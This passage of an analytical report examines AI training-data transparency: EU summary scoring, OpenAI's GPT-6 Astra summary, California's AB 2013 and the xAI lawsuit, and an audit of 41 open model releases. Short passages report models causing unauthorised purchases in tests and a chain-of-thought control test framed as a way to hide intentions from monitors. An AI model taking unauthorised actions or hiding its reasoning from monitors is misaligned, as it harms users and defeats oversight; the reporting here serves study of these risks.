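Bria AI, which makes image generators, states that it trained Bria 3.2 only on licensed data. The template requires little information about licensed data, so, judging by the weights, only 403 of the 1,510 transparency points applied. Bria earned 350.5 of them, or 86.97 percent, a B+. It lost points for omitting information such as a version number and its contact details, but scored 100 percent for transparency in all six sections about data sources and processing. If the inapplicable points had counted as zeros, Bria would have scored 23 percent and failed. If the researchers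 had averaged the section scores as their paper describes, it would have scored 92.5 percent and received an A.

A reader would learn no more about Bria's data from either alternative. Bria earned its perfect score on private datasets by answering the few questions the Commission asked, and its answers don't identify any rightsholder or collection. A reader would learn far more from a summary that named twenty public datasets but omitted their versions, though that summary would score lower on public datasets.

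Under the rule, answering "no" also helps a developer's score. Questions on scraped data carry 463 of the transparency points, more than any other section, and a developer that says it used no crawlers avoids nearly all of them. SmolLM3, Apertus and Bria each scored 100 percent on that section, with most of its questions marked as not applicable. Nothing suggests that any of the three gave a false answer, but the evaluators could not check.

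Blankvoort and colleagues state that they count optional fields as mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more than the minimum. GPT-5.5's clarity score for scraped data does not fit that rule. The section has 189 clarity points, including 60 for optional disclosures such as the web addresses of individual works, but the score of 94.57 percent matches 122 points out of 129. The evaluators seem to have treated empty optional fields as inapplicable, which favours the developer.

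### The first five results

In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries and found none from the best-known developers, but four from smaller ones: Hugging Face (SmolLM3), the Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus), the Polish project SpeakLeash (Bielik) and Bria AI. They also graded a "data summary card" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template although Microsoft had not labelled it a public summary. The scores are percentages.

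| Model | Clarity | Completeness | Consistency | Correctness | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 82.25 | 94.39 | 100 | 98.48 | 92.90 (A) | 97.14 (A+) |
| Bielik | 92.74 | 82.48 | 100 | 88.65 | 88.02 (B+) | 71.11 (C+) |
| Bria | 90.59 | 79.76 | 100 | 90.82 | 86.97 (B+) | 94.74 (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 73.10 | 89.12 | 95.10 | 76.74 | 82.50 (B+) | 86.01 (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 28.89 | 28.65 | 100 | 27.08 | 33.30 (D) | 24.54 (F) |

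Apertus came first because its developers filled in every field, marking those that did not apply. It lost a few points for irrelevant material. SpeakLeash referred readers to external papers for some of its sources, and Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data and put the information in the next one. Microsoft omitted whole sections and answered the question about using public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

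Phi-4 still scored 100 percent for consistency. A document with few statements has little room for contradictions, so a high consistency score is weak evidence of quality unless completeness is also high.

One researcher scored each summary, and the other then checked the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but the second researcher never scored a summary independently, so nobody knows how much two evaluators would differ. They also compared the totals with their own impressions and judged the totals fair, but this is a weak test because they had chosen the weights themselves.

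Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had only five documents, from the law's earliest stage. Developers may dispute the metrics and weights, which will need revision as more summaries appear. No developers, copyright holders or regulators took part in designing or validating the scheme. The researchers also didn't know why the Commission had included some fields and left out others, so they sometimes struggled to decide what an ideal answer would be.

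The researchers invited the four developers with labelled summaries to discuss the results, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time the paper was written. The team confirmed the problems, promised to take them into account in its next summary, and thought the scheme could help small and open developers fill in the form.

### From five summaries to eighty

The large developers took longer to publish summaries. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained that major companies were releasing models without them, and cited the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had only a short passage on training data. In January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required, while Mistral did not reply. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries in early March, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI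 Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026).

That changed as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated 7 August, reported finding 39 summaries. By early December, the project's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, with 64 graded and 16 awaiting grades.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
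|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+, A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A, B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+, B+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | 1 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C+, C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ for one, C for seven | D+ |

None of the four largest American developers in the table has a grade above C+. GPT-6 Astra, whose summary the next section covers in detail, has the same two grades as OpenAI's other models, and Phi-4 is still last.

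Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does not seem to explain the gap. Microsoft put Phi-4's weights on Hugging Face, and DeepSeek-V4, another open-weight model, has a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. The top-graded developers tend to be willing to build a corpus whose sources they can name. Blankvoort and colleagues describe most of them as small organisations with an emphasis on data transparency. Such developers can fill in the form more easily and have less justification for leaving it empty.

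The lab also lists 46 models that, according to its preliminary analysis, need a summary but lack one. Anthropic has six of these, OpenAI has four, and Google has 14, including Veo 3.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some may not need their own summary, because the Commission lets a developer use one summary for several models if their summaries would be identical. The lab wondered in August whether this could explain why OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it criticised Google for describing a whole family of models in one document even when the models differ significantly.

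The August findings also explain why so many grades are mediocre. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so readers could not look up which pages it contained. Some wrote that they "may" take a measure against illegal content, which leaves open whether they did. None listed the domains they had scraped, although the template explicitly calls for them.

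Copyright holders have a practical need for that list. The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the chatbot Gemini, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026) advised the Court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the two questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, since nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. His opinion does not bind the Court. A list of domains could have supported that assumption if the publisher's site had been large enough to appear on it.

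### What the correctness score measures

The scorecard in AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* is typical of those for large developers. OpenAI's summary scored 94.44 percent for consistency and 86.63 for correctness, but only 58.44 for clarity and 63.43 for completeness. Its total transparency score was 67.59. The high consistency score adds little to the total because that dimension has so few points.

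OpenAI scored low because it left out information. It described only Common Crawl under large public datasets, mentioned languages without listing them exactly, and gave a general business address instead of a specific contact. Its account of private datasets scored 27 percent for completeness because it lacked much of the information the template recommends.

The evaluators scored the correctness of OpenAI's summary without having seen its corpus. Only someone with access to the corpus could check many of the correctness metrics, such as whether the token count is accurate, whether the developer used the crawlers it lists, and whether its account of its synthetic data is true. According to its methodology page, the lab assumes for now that the information is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. The evaluators can lower the score if evidence of an error emerges later.

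The correctness faults listed on GPT-5.5's card are therefore minor, and none is a false statement about the corpus. OpenAI wrote some dates in the wrong format, gave an inexact date for its newest data, and didn't link to the authoritative copy of the document. The scores for scraped data are also consistent with a zero on whether the list of domains is accurate, which would mean that OpenAI lost correctness points for a list it had not provided. It appears to have lost 25 points each under completeness, accessibility and comprehension for the same omission. Phi-4's correctness score of 27 percent also reflects missing sections, which is why it nearly equals the model's completeness score.

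The lab's "correctness" score therefore mostly measures format, completeness and internal consistency. A developer could invent a plausible corpus, describe it carefully and receive full marks. Blankvoort and colleagues could hardly have checked the facts without access to the data, but the label suggests that somebody did. A score of "not assessed" would have been more accurate for most of these questions.

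### The AI Office's requests for information

A regulator can demand evidence that academics cannot. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the complaint tool and secure whistleblower channel that the office opened to support those powers. A whistleblower with access to the training files could expose a false summary that looks perfect to outsiders.

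The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler found the Office's earlier approach very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them.

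AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that the requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. A company that ignores one can expect a second and then a fine. The maximum fine for breaking the rule on summaries itself is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By late November the enforcement news had moved towards safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) led with the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

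Under the Commission's notice, the AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether particular content was used to train the model. A copyright holder who doubts a summary has to use mediation or the courts.

### What a grade can mean for a model's behaviour

The Commission did not design the template to reveal how models behave, but two of its purposes, helping companies avoid discrimination and helping researchers study harms, require some knowledge of how data affect a model. A few fields help with this. A list of languages gives some idea of where a model will be weak, and OpenAI lost points on GPT-5.5 for not providing one. The names of the models that generated synthetic data may point to inherited biases.

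The grades are much less informative. GPT Images 2.0, which generates pictures, and GPT-6 Astra, which writes text and code, both have a C+ and a D+. Blankvoort and colleagues did not compare grades with any measure of behaviour, and they weighted the questions to reflect the needs of people enforcing their rights. Questions on scraped data carry 31 percent of the transparency points, while the "other sources" subsection carries 4 percent. That subsection covers human-labelled datasets and human feedback, which developers use in post-training, along with digitised books and everything else without its own heading.

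Because of trade secrecy, the summaries omit more of the information an auditor would want. The notice covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but developers need not state which data they used at which stage or in what proportions. When a company modifies somebody else's model, its summary covers only the data it added. Hugging Face, for instance, based SmolLM3 on an earlier model that had no summary, and the evaluators did not penalise the company for this. The template also does not require information about documents that a model retrieves while answering, even though the Commission concedes that these may significantly influence the model's output.

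Two of the scheme's metrics reward developers for withholding information relevant to model behaviour. One, a clarity metric with a weight of 10, requires developers to describe the types of content without saying why they included it. OpenAI lost points on GPT-5.5 for explaining its goals. The other penalises developers for explaining, in the field on illegal content, how they selected data to make the model more capable. Both metrics follow the template's instructions and keep the form uncluttered for copyright holders. But an auditor of model behaviour would want to know if a developer had added a dataset to make its model more persuasive or more obedient, for example. Orr (2026) argues more broadly, in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, that mandates to disclose what datasets contain will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind the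 datasets remain hidden.

A good grade is mainly useful to an auditor as a sign that the data can be found. Apertus scored 100 percent on public datasets, a category in which the evaluators check names, versions and links. An auditor worried about a particular behaviour can download those datasets and search them. An auditor who reads only that a developer used Common Crawl must first guess which of its many releases to search.

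## OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra, read dimension by dimension

OpenAI completed the Commission's form for GPT-6 Astra the day before the model went on the EU market. The evaluators in Dublin gave the resulting seven-page document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It makes a good worked example because OpenAI left almost nothing blank and readers can compare it with the company's two earlier summaries, the model's system card, and its disclosure under Californian law.

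### Completeness

The part of the form that lists data sources has 28 fields, not counting the boxes for additional comments. OpenAI filled in all 28, but one answer is "N/A". Completeness is therefore 1 if "N/A" counts as an answer and 27/28, or 0.96, if it doesn't.

Half of the 28 fields are yes-or-no questions or lists of media, which a developer can answer without identifying any data. The other 14 require a written answer. The last column below has a "yes" if the answer contains something a reader can look up, such as a name, a date or a stated rule.

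| Written field | OpenAI's answer, shortened | Specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl | Yes |
| Other public datasets | Broad datasets from repositories, platforms and websites | No |
| Publicly known private datasets | N/A | No |
| Other private datasets | Data from third parties in diverse domains | No |
| Crawler's name | GPTBot | Yes |
| Crawler's purposes | Gathering training content, with a link to details | Yes |
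| Crawler's behaviour | Respects robots.txt, avoids paywalls | Yes |
| Crawling period | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Yes |
| Content crawled | Reference, scientific, government and general material | No |
| Most relevant domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories | No |
| Products that supplied user data | Products "such as" ChatGPT and Codex | Yes |
| General-purpose models that generated data | OpenAI's own, "including" GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Yes |
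| Other models that generated data | Specialised internal and third-party models | No |
| Other sources | Data from staff, vendors and professionals | No |

Seven of the fourteen answers are specific, which gives a score of 0.5, but three of those seven describe the crawler rather than the data. A stricter count would include only answers that identify data an outsider could obtain. Only Common Crawl would qualify, although its version isn't given, and the score would be 1/14, or 0.07.

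The field for domain names is the clearest example of a developer completing a field without giving the information requested. OpenAI lists categories, such as "region-specific portals", instead of the top domains, and names no sites.

OpenAI ticked text, image, audio and video as media for which it used public datasets, but the only large public dataset it named was a source of text. If none of its public image datasets passed the Commission's 3 percent threshold for large datasets, OpenAI must have used at least 34, since 33 could supply at most 99 percent of the images. The same goes for audio and video. This is possible, but a regulator might reasonably ask about it.

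OpenAI ticked the top size range for all four media. For text, that range is more than 10 trillion tokens, with no upper limit. Maynard compared eleven models and found that six reported text in that range, including GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters.

### Consistency

OpenAI's two answers about user data seem to contradict each other. OpenAI ticked "no" on whether it trained the model on people's interactions with "the AI model". It ticked "yes" on whether it used interactions with its other products, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, even though a conversation in ChatGPT is an interaction with an OpenAI model.

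The "no" could well be true. If "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra itself, the public could not have talked to it before its release, so the conversations in the training data were with its predecessors. But OpenAI writes that its disclosures on types and quantities of data also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the "no" will become false if OpenAI trains a later release on people's conversations with Astra. On either reading, an auditor learns that people's use of OpenAI's products supplied training data, but not how much, or whether OpenAI chose conversations that users had rated highly.

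The crawling period is harder to explain. OpenAI gives it as approximately March 2013 to May 2026 and names GPTBot as the only crawler. But the start date is more than two years before OpenAI was founded, in December 2015, and more than ten years before it announced GPTBot, in August 2023.

The GPT-6 Astra summary also puts the start of crawling about five years earlier than OpenAI's summaries from five weeks before, without explaining the change. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), last updated on 29 July, gives the start as "approximately 2018". *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), from the following day, gives the same year.

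OpenAI may have acquired an archive of old web pages from someone who had been crawling since 2013, and given the age of the pages instead of the date it obtained them. The form also covers crawling done on a developer's behalf. If someone else crawled for OpenAI, the date is correct but the list of crawlers is incomplete. OpenAI may also have changed how it dates its data, or someone may have made a mistake.

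The discrepancy matters most to website owners. OpenAI writes that its crawler respects instructions addressed to GPTBot in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may take from a site. Site owners could not have named GPTBot before OpenAI announced it, so this opt-out was unavailable for roughly the first ten of the thirteen years. OpenAI may have applied later opt-outs to older pages. It says it does this for public web datasets where the signals are available, but does not say so about its own crawls.

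A consistency score is unlikely to reveal any of this. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gave another OpenAI summary 100 percent for consistency in every section, but its evaluators look for contradictions within a single summary. The change from 2018 to 2013 is visible only when two summaries are compared.

The wording also changes little from one model's summary to the next. Apart from the model's name, only two of the 28 fields on data sources differ between the GPT-6 Astra summary and either of the summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2: the crawling period and the list of models that generated data. This is ambiguity in Wand and Wang's sense, because almost the same description stands for three different corpora.

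### Timeliness

One question on the form is when the developer last acquired data. OpenAI answered that the datasets come from "varying time periods, with some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Taken literally, this gives no latest date, because OpenAI could have collected the rest later. OpenAI probably means that it stopped collecting data on 6 August, four weeks before the release.

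Even with an exact date, nobody could calculate a timeliness score for the corpus, because OpenAI does not disclose how much of the text is recent. Suppose news pages stay useful for twelve months and were new when OpenAI collected them. Under the formula of Ballou and colleagues, with the exponent at 1, a page from 6 August scores 0.92 on release day, and a page from March 2013 scores 0. The average could lie anywhere between these figures.

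The date also affects how far readers can trust OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model before release, describes a hacking test built from software vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI chose them because they were newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the point after which its training data covers few events. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the model-benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, puts that cutoff at April 2026.

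The three dates are April for the model's knowledge, May for the end of crawling, and 6 August for the newest data. They are compatible if the summer data were, for example, post-training exercises rather than web pages. But if OpenAI collected any security news in June or July, some of the supposedly new vulnerabilities could have been in the training data. Readers cannot tell from the summary, because the crawl is the only individual source that OpenAI dates.

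### Provenance

OpenAI's answer on synthetic data is among its most informative. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generated training data for Astra. It named only GPT-5.4 as a source of such data for GPT-5.5, and it named GPT-5, its "o-series" and the GPT-4 family for GPT-5.2. These answers partly show which models were trained on data from which others, which is useful because a model may inherit traits from the models that generated its data.

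The tree doesn't show which of the three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, Terra or Sol, generated the data. An auditor who suspects that Astra inherited a habit would want to know, because the three behave differently. In OpenAI's tests of workplace tasks without its usual instructions on when to ask for approval, Terra caused unintended harm such as unauthorised purchases in 13.5 percent of cases, Sol in 18.8 percent and Luna in 19.7 percent. The word "including" also means that other models may have generated some of the data.

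The next field covers models that are not on the market. OpenAI writes that it uses "specialized internal and third-party models", which may generate examples for reasoning, coding, safety and other subjects, but it does not name any of them. This omission is unfortunate because the safety examples are the most likely to affect the behaviour that an auditor cares about.

The system card describes GPT-Red, an automated agent that invents attacks on other models. OpenAI says it trained Astra against such attacks to make it more resistant. It kept one attacking model out of training so that it could test Astra on unfamiliar attacks. GPT-Red therefore appears to be one of the internal models that the summary does not name. OpenAI had already made the name public, so secrecy does not explain the omission.

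### What the system card adds

The system card is even less specific about data sources than the summary. In it, OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI leaves out the list of sources it gave in the equivalent passage for GPT-5, which Open Future quotes: public information from the internet, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers.

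The card is much more useful on post-training. OpenAI taught the model its Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, by having it work through many varied examples. OpenAI also added training for conversations with teenagers, for signs of mental-health problems and for actions that need a user's approval, and it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. The summary's only example of data made by people is a set of tasks representing office work, which OpenAI created with experienced professionals.

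OpenAI also attributes Astra's better alignment to changes that range from the composition of its pretraining data to how it was graded during reinforcement learning, when a model receives rewards for good answers or actions. OpenAI does not describe how the composition changed. The summary's description of Astra's training text is identical to the one for GPT-5.5, apart from the model's name.

### The California disclosure

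California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, copyright, licensing, personal information, cleaning and processing, collection dates, the date of first use, and synthetic data. Developers must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, which the EU form does not require.

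The law does not define how much detail a summary needs, and it allows estimates and ranges. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), many developers seem to have waited to see what the largest companies would publish. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) compares the first two disclosures. OpenAI wrote a short narrative, while Anthropic followed the statute's numbered list and mentioned its web crawler. Both touched on all twelve topics without naming any datasets.

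OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five paragraphs. It names no model, crawler or dataset and gives the total size as "trillions of tokens", though it would still rate highly if scored by the topics it mentions. The European document names both Common Crawl and GPTBot, so the difference in specificity must come from the forms and not from OpenAI being unable to answer.

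In the California text, OpenAI also writes that it started collecting data in approximately 2018, which agrees with the crawling dates in its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 but not in the one for Astra. It says it first used its datasets in 2021, which is odd because it released GPT-3 in 2020, unless it means only the systems it still offers. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for more information, but Astra's barely covers the sources of its data.

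### The challenge to AB 2013

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. Its main argument concerns trade secrets. Training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", the company argued, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists claims under three constitutional amendments. xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation (the Fifth), compels it to speak (the First), and is too vague to follow (the Fourteenth).

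The two sides also disagree about who benefits from the law. Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill, said consumers could use the information to "compare competing systems and services". xAI replied that the law gives competitors a roadmap to its methods, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports.

On 4 March 2026 (Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But to win on the property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish consisted of trade secrets, and PPC Land reports that its argument was too abstract. Loring (2026), a lawyer, points out that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

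xAI appealed. California told the appeals court that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute, which supports California, argues that technology companies control what the public can learn about systems that increasingly shape online life. Another supporter makes a more pointed objection in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*: xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

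OpenAI's disclosure weakens xAI's claim that compliance destroys secrets, because a competitor could probably learn little from five paragraphs that name no dataset. But consumers cannot use those paragraphs to compare OpenAI's systems with each other, let alone with Grok, which also weakens the case for the law. If the courts accept such a disclosure, the law will do little to harm developers or benefit the public, but if they require more, xAI's objection becomes stronger.

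### What a behaviour auditor would ask

An auditor of behaviour would first ask for the share of each source. A corpus with 1 percent forum posts and one with 40 percent could fit the same summary but would probably produce different models. The auditor would also want to know what post-training taught the model and what the reward signals encouraged.

Overlap with test sets makes test results misleading. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI warns that the model may have seen those flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and succeeded with that. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without writing out any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol,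 but noted that contamination might have inflated the estimate.

The table marks which of the auditor's questions have a field in the EU template.

| Question | Field in the template? | Best public answer for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the data came from each source? | No, only a size range per medium | None |
| Which data did the developer use in post-training? | Partly: a box for other sources, without stages | Office tasks; the system card describes several other kinds |
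| What did the reward signals encourage and penalise? | No | Penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions, from the system card |
| Which models generated data? | Yes | Three names, with others left out |
| What did each model generate, and how much? | No | A list of possible subjects |
| Which test sets overlap with the training data? | No | Warnings about individual tests, from the system card |
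| What did the filters remove, apart from illegal content? | Only an optional box | "N/A" in that box; mentions of quality and safety filters elsewhere |
| Is the model based on an earlier one? | Yes | No |

Only two of the eight questions have a field of their own. OpenAI could have answered several of the others in the optional box. On its help page *EU AI Act*, OpenAI invites European customers to request further documentation, but an outside auditor might not be a customer.

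The summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra give the same answers, but the two models behaved very differently when OpenAI tested whether they could control their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. OpenAI told them, for example, to alternate capital and small letters throughout. This ability is a safety concern because a model that can shape its reasoning could also hide its intentions from people who monitor it. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7 percent of the time and Astra 60.9 percent. The cause may not be the data, since the models could differ in many other ways. OpenAI knows exactly what it trained them on and is still investigating. It has found that the ability grew during reinforcement learning, a stage for which the summary template has no field.

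## Pretraining disclosure compared across 41 model releases

OpenAI reuses so much wording between its summaries that comparing them reveals little about how the training data changed. Other developers write a new technical report for each model, and a fact that appears in one report may be missing from the next. In October 2026 two researchers measured how often this happens. They used part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an assessment of AI companies that academics at Stanford and other American universities began in 2023. (A *foundation model* is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model.)

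### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

The Index consists of 100 questions, called indicators. Each one names a piece of information and sets a standard for it. A company gets 1 if its public disclosures meet the standard and 0 if they don't, and the total is its score. The score measures completeness as a simple ratio, in which all 100 required items count equally.

The Index's standards make it stricter than a count of completed fields. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), gave no credit for data sources to a company that wrote only that its data came from the internet or from "licensed sources". The current indicator for data size requires a figure accurate to one significant digit for each medium. OpenAI's answer on the EU form, "more than 10 trillion tokens", would not meet this requirement.

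*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points.

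### The fall from 58 to 40

The mean score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 2023 mean of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Companies disclosed least about training data. On the five indicators for data properties (size, languages, domains, outside access and replicability), they averaged 15 percent, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero. They averaged 31 percent on disclosing how they acquired their data. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. No company adequately disclosed *train-test overlap*, which is how much material from a model's evaluation tests appears in its training data.

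The 17-point fall exaggerates the decline. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team deliberately made several others stricter. The 2025 edition also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. Scores for the nine companies assessed in both years fell by only five or six points on average, and two of them improved.

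Individual disclosures are better evidence of a real decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information for its new flagship.

### How the audit of 41 releases worked

The Index compares companies, and its indicators changed in 2025, so it is a poor guide to whether documentation improves from one model to the next. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applies the same 24 indicators from the 2025 Index to 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is one release or a group of variants that the developer documented together. A group gets credit for an indicator if at least one variant meets it.

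Seven of the 24 indicators cover how the developer acquired its data, three cover how it processed the data, five cover the data's properties, four cover computing power, and three cover the training method. One covers the models from which the new model was derived, and one covers train-test overlap. Islam and Zaman counted only information about pretraining. They also left out the Index's two indicators on the sources and purpose of synthetic data, although a developer may use such data in pretraining.

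The audit covers only text models with downloadable weights, so it excludes GPT, Claude and Gemini. Islam and Zaman classed 27 of the models as open-weight and 14 as fully open. Developers of the fully open models also provide training code and either the data or enough information to help outsiders reproduce the work. Nearly all the entries have a technical report, so the sample probably favours well-documented models.

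GPT-5.6 did the first round of coding. Islam and Zaman gave it the Index's published reports as examples, and for each indicator it extracted the evidence, wrote a justification and proposed a score. One researcher then checked all 984 decisions against the sources, and the other checked them again. Because the second researcher could see the existing records, the two did not produce independent scores and could not calculate a rate of agreement. They do not report how many of the model's scores they changed, so readers cannot tell how reliable its scoring was.

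### Open-weight and fully open models

The mean score was 8.90 out of 24 and the median was 6. Open-weight models scored from 1 to 10, with a mean of 5.19. Fully open models scored from 14 to 18, with a mean of 16.07, so every fully open model scored higher than every open-weight one.

Islam and Zaman warn that the gap partly follows from how they defined the groups. All the fully open models, and none of the open-weight ones, met the indicators for code access and replicable data. These two indicators account for two of the 11 points between the groups' averages. Another 3.7 points come from four indicators on licensed data and data from the developer's own products. A developer can meet these by stating that it used no such data, which is easy if it trained only on public datasets. Together, the six indicators account for about half the gap.

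### What a total hides

Ten families had more than one entry, which gave 24 pairs of successive releases. The total fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all pairs, later releases gained 28 indicators and lost 38.

The change in a total is the number of gains minus the number of losses, so very different combinations of gains and losses can produce the same change. The table gives three of the pairs. OLMo is a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama is Meta's open-weight family, and Phi is Microsoft's.

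| Pair | Total | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 to OLMo 3 | 17 to 17 | Crawling, domain composition, hardware | Amount of computing power, its provider, model dependencies |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 6 to 8 | Processing methods, purposes and techniques; hardware | Usage data, language composition |
| Phi 3 to Phi 4 | 9 to 7 | Processing methods and techniques | Usage data, notice to users, licensed sources, payment for licences |

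For OLMo, six indicators changed while the total stayed at 17. OLMo 3 is more useful to an auditor who wants to know which subjects dominate the corpus, because its developers disclosed the domain composition. But it lost the indicator for dependencies, which an auditor needs when they suspect that the model picked up a behavior from another model.

Llama 3.1 has a higher total than Llama 2, but its documentation is less useful for studying how the model handles different languages. Meta described the software that identified languages in the corpus and reported that 8 percent of the training mix was multilingual. It did not give the share of each language, so an auditor cannot tell how much Hindi the training mix contained. Meta also did not clearly disclose whether it trained Llama 3.1 on data from its own products.

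Only three of the 24 pairs lost indicators without a fall in the total: these two and the step from Phi 1.5 to Phi 3. Of the 38 losses, 32 occurred in pairs where the total also fell. A falling total is therefore a useful warning that something has gone missing, but a reader has to check the separate indicators to find out what.

### When earlier documentation still counts

A developer that doesn't change its data has little reason to describe it again. Islam and Zaman therefore gave credit for information in an earlier report, but only if the developer explicitly said it still applied to the new model. They did not infer from a shared family name that two models had the same data.

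DeepSeek's models seem to show the effect of this rule. DeepSeekMoE and DeepSeek-V2 each kept all six points that the company's first language model earned, and the audit lists that model's report as a source for both. It does not list the report as a source for DeepSeek-V3, which lost credit for the indicators on processing methods and purposes. By DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the total had fallen to three.

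The rule is strict, since a developer loses a point for not saying that nothing has changed, even when that is true. But it helps auditors, who would otherwise have to guess whether a two-year-old description of a filter still applies. The losses do not show that developers withdrew documents, changed their practices or intended to hide anything. Islam and Zaman also assessed the documentation available in 2026 rather than on each release date, so older models had more time to accumulate it. They recommend that developers publish a short record with every release, stating which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed.

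The results also give a rough measure of how much documentation carries over from one model version to the next. The earlier models in the 24 pairs met 173 indicators in total, and their successors still met 135 of these, or 78 percent. The share was 69 percent for open-weight models and 92 percent for fully open ones, although only four pairs were fully open.

This comparison measures whether developers continue to disclose something, not whether their disclosures are consistent. Two reports can both meet an indicator while contradicting each other. For example, OpenAI changed the reported start of its crawling from 2018 to 2013 between summaries, and a scorer who checked only for a date would have given both a point.

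### The indicators that bear on behaviour

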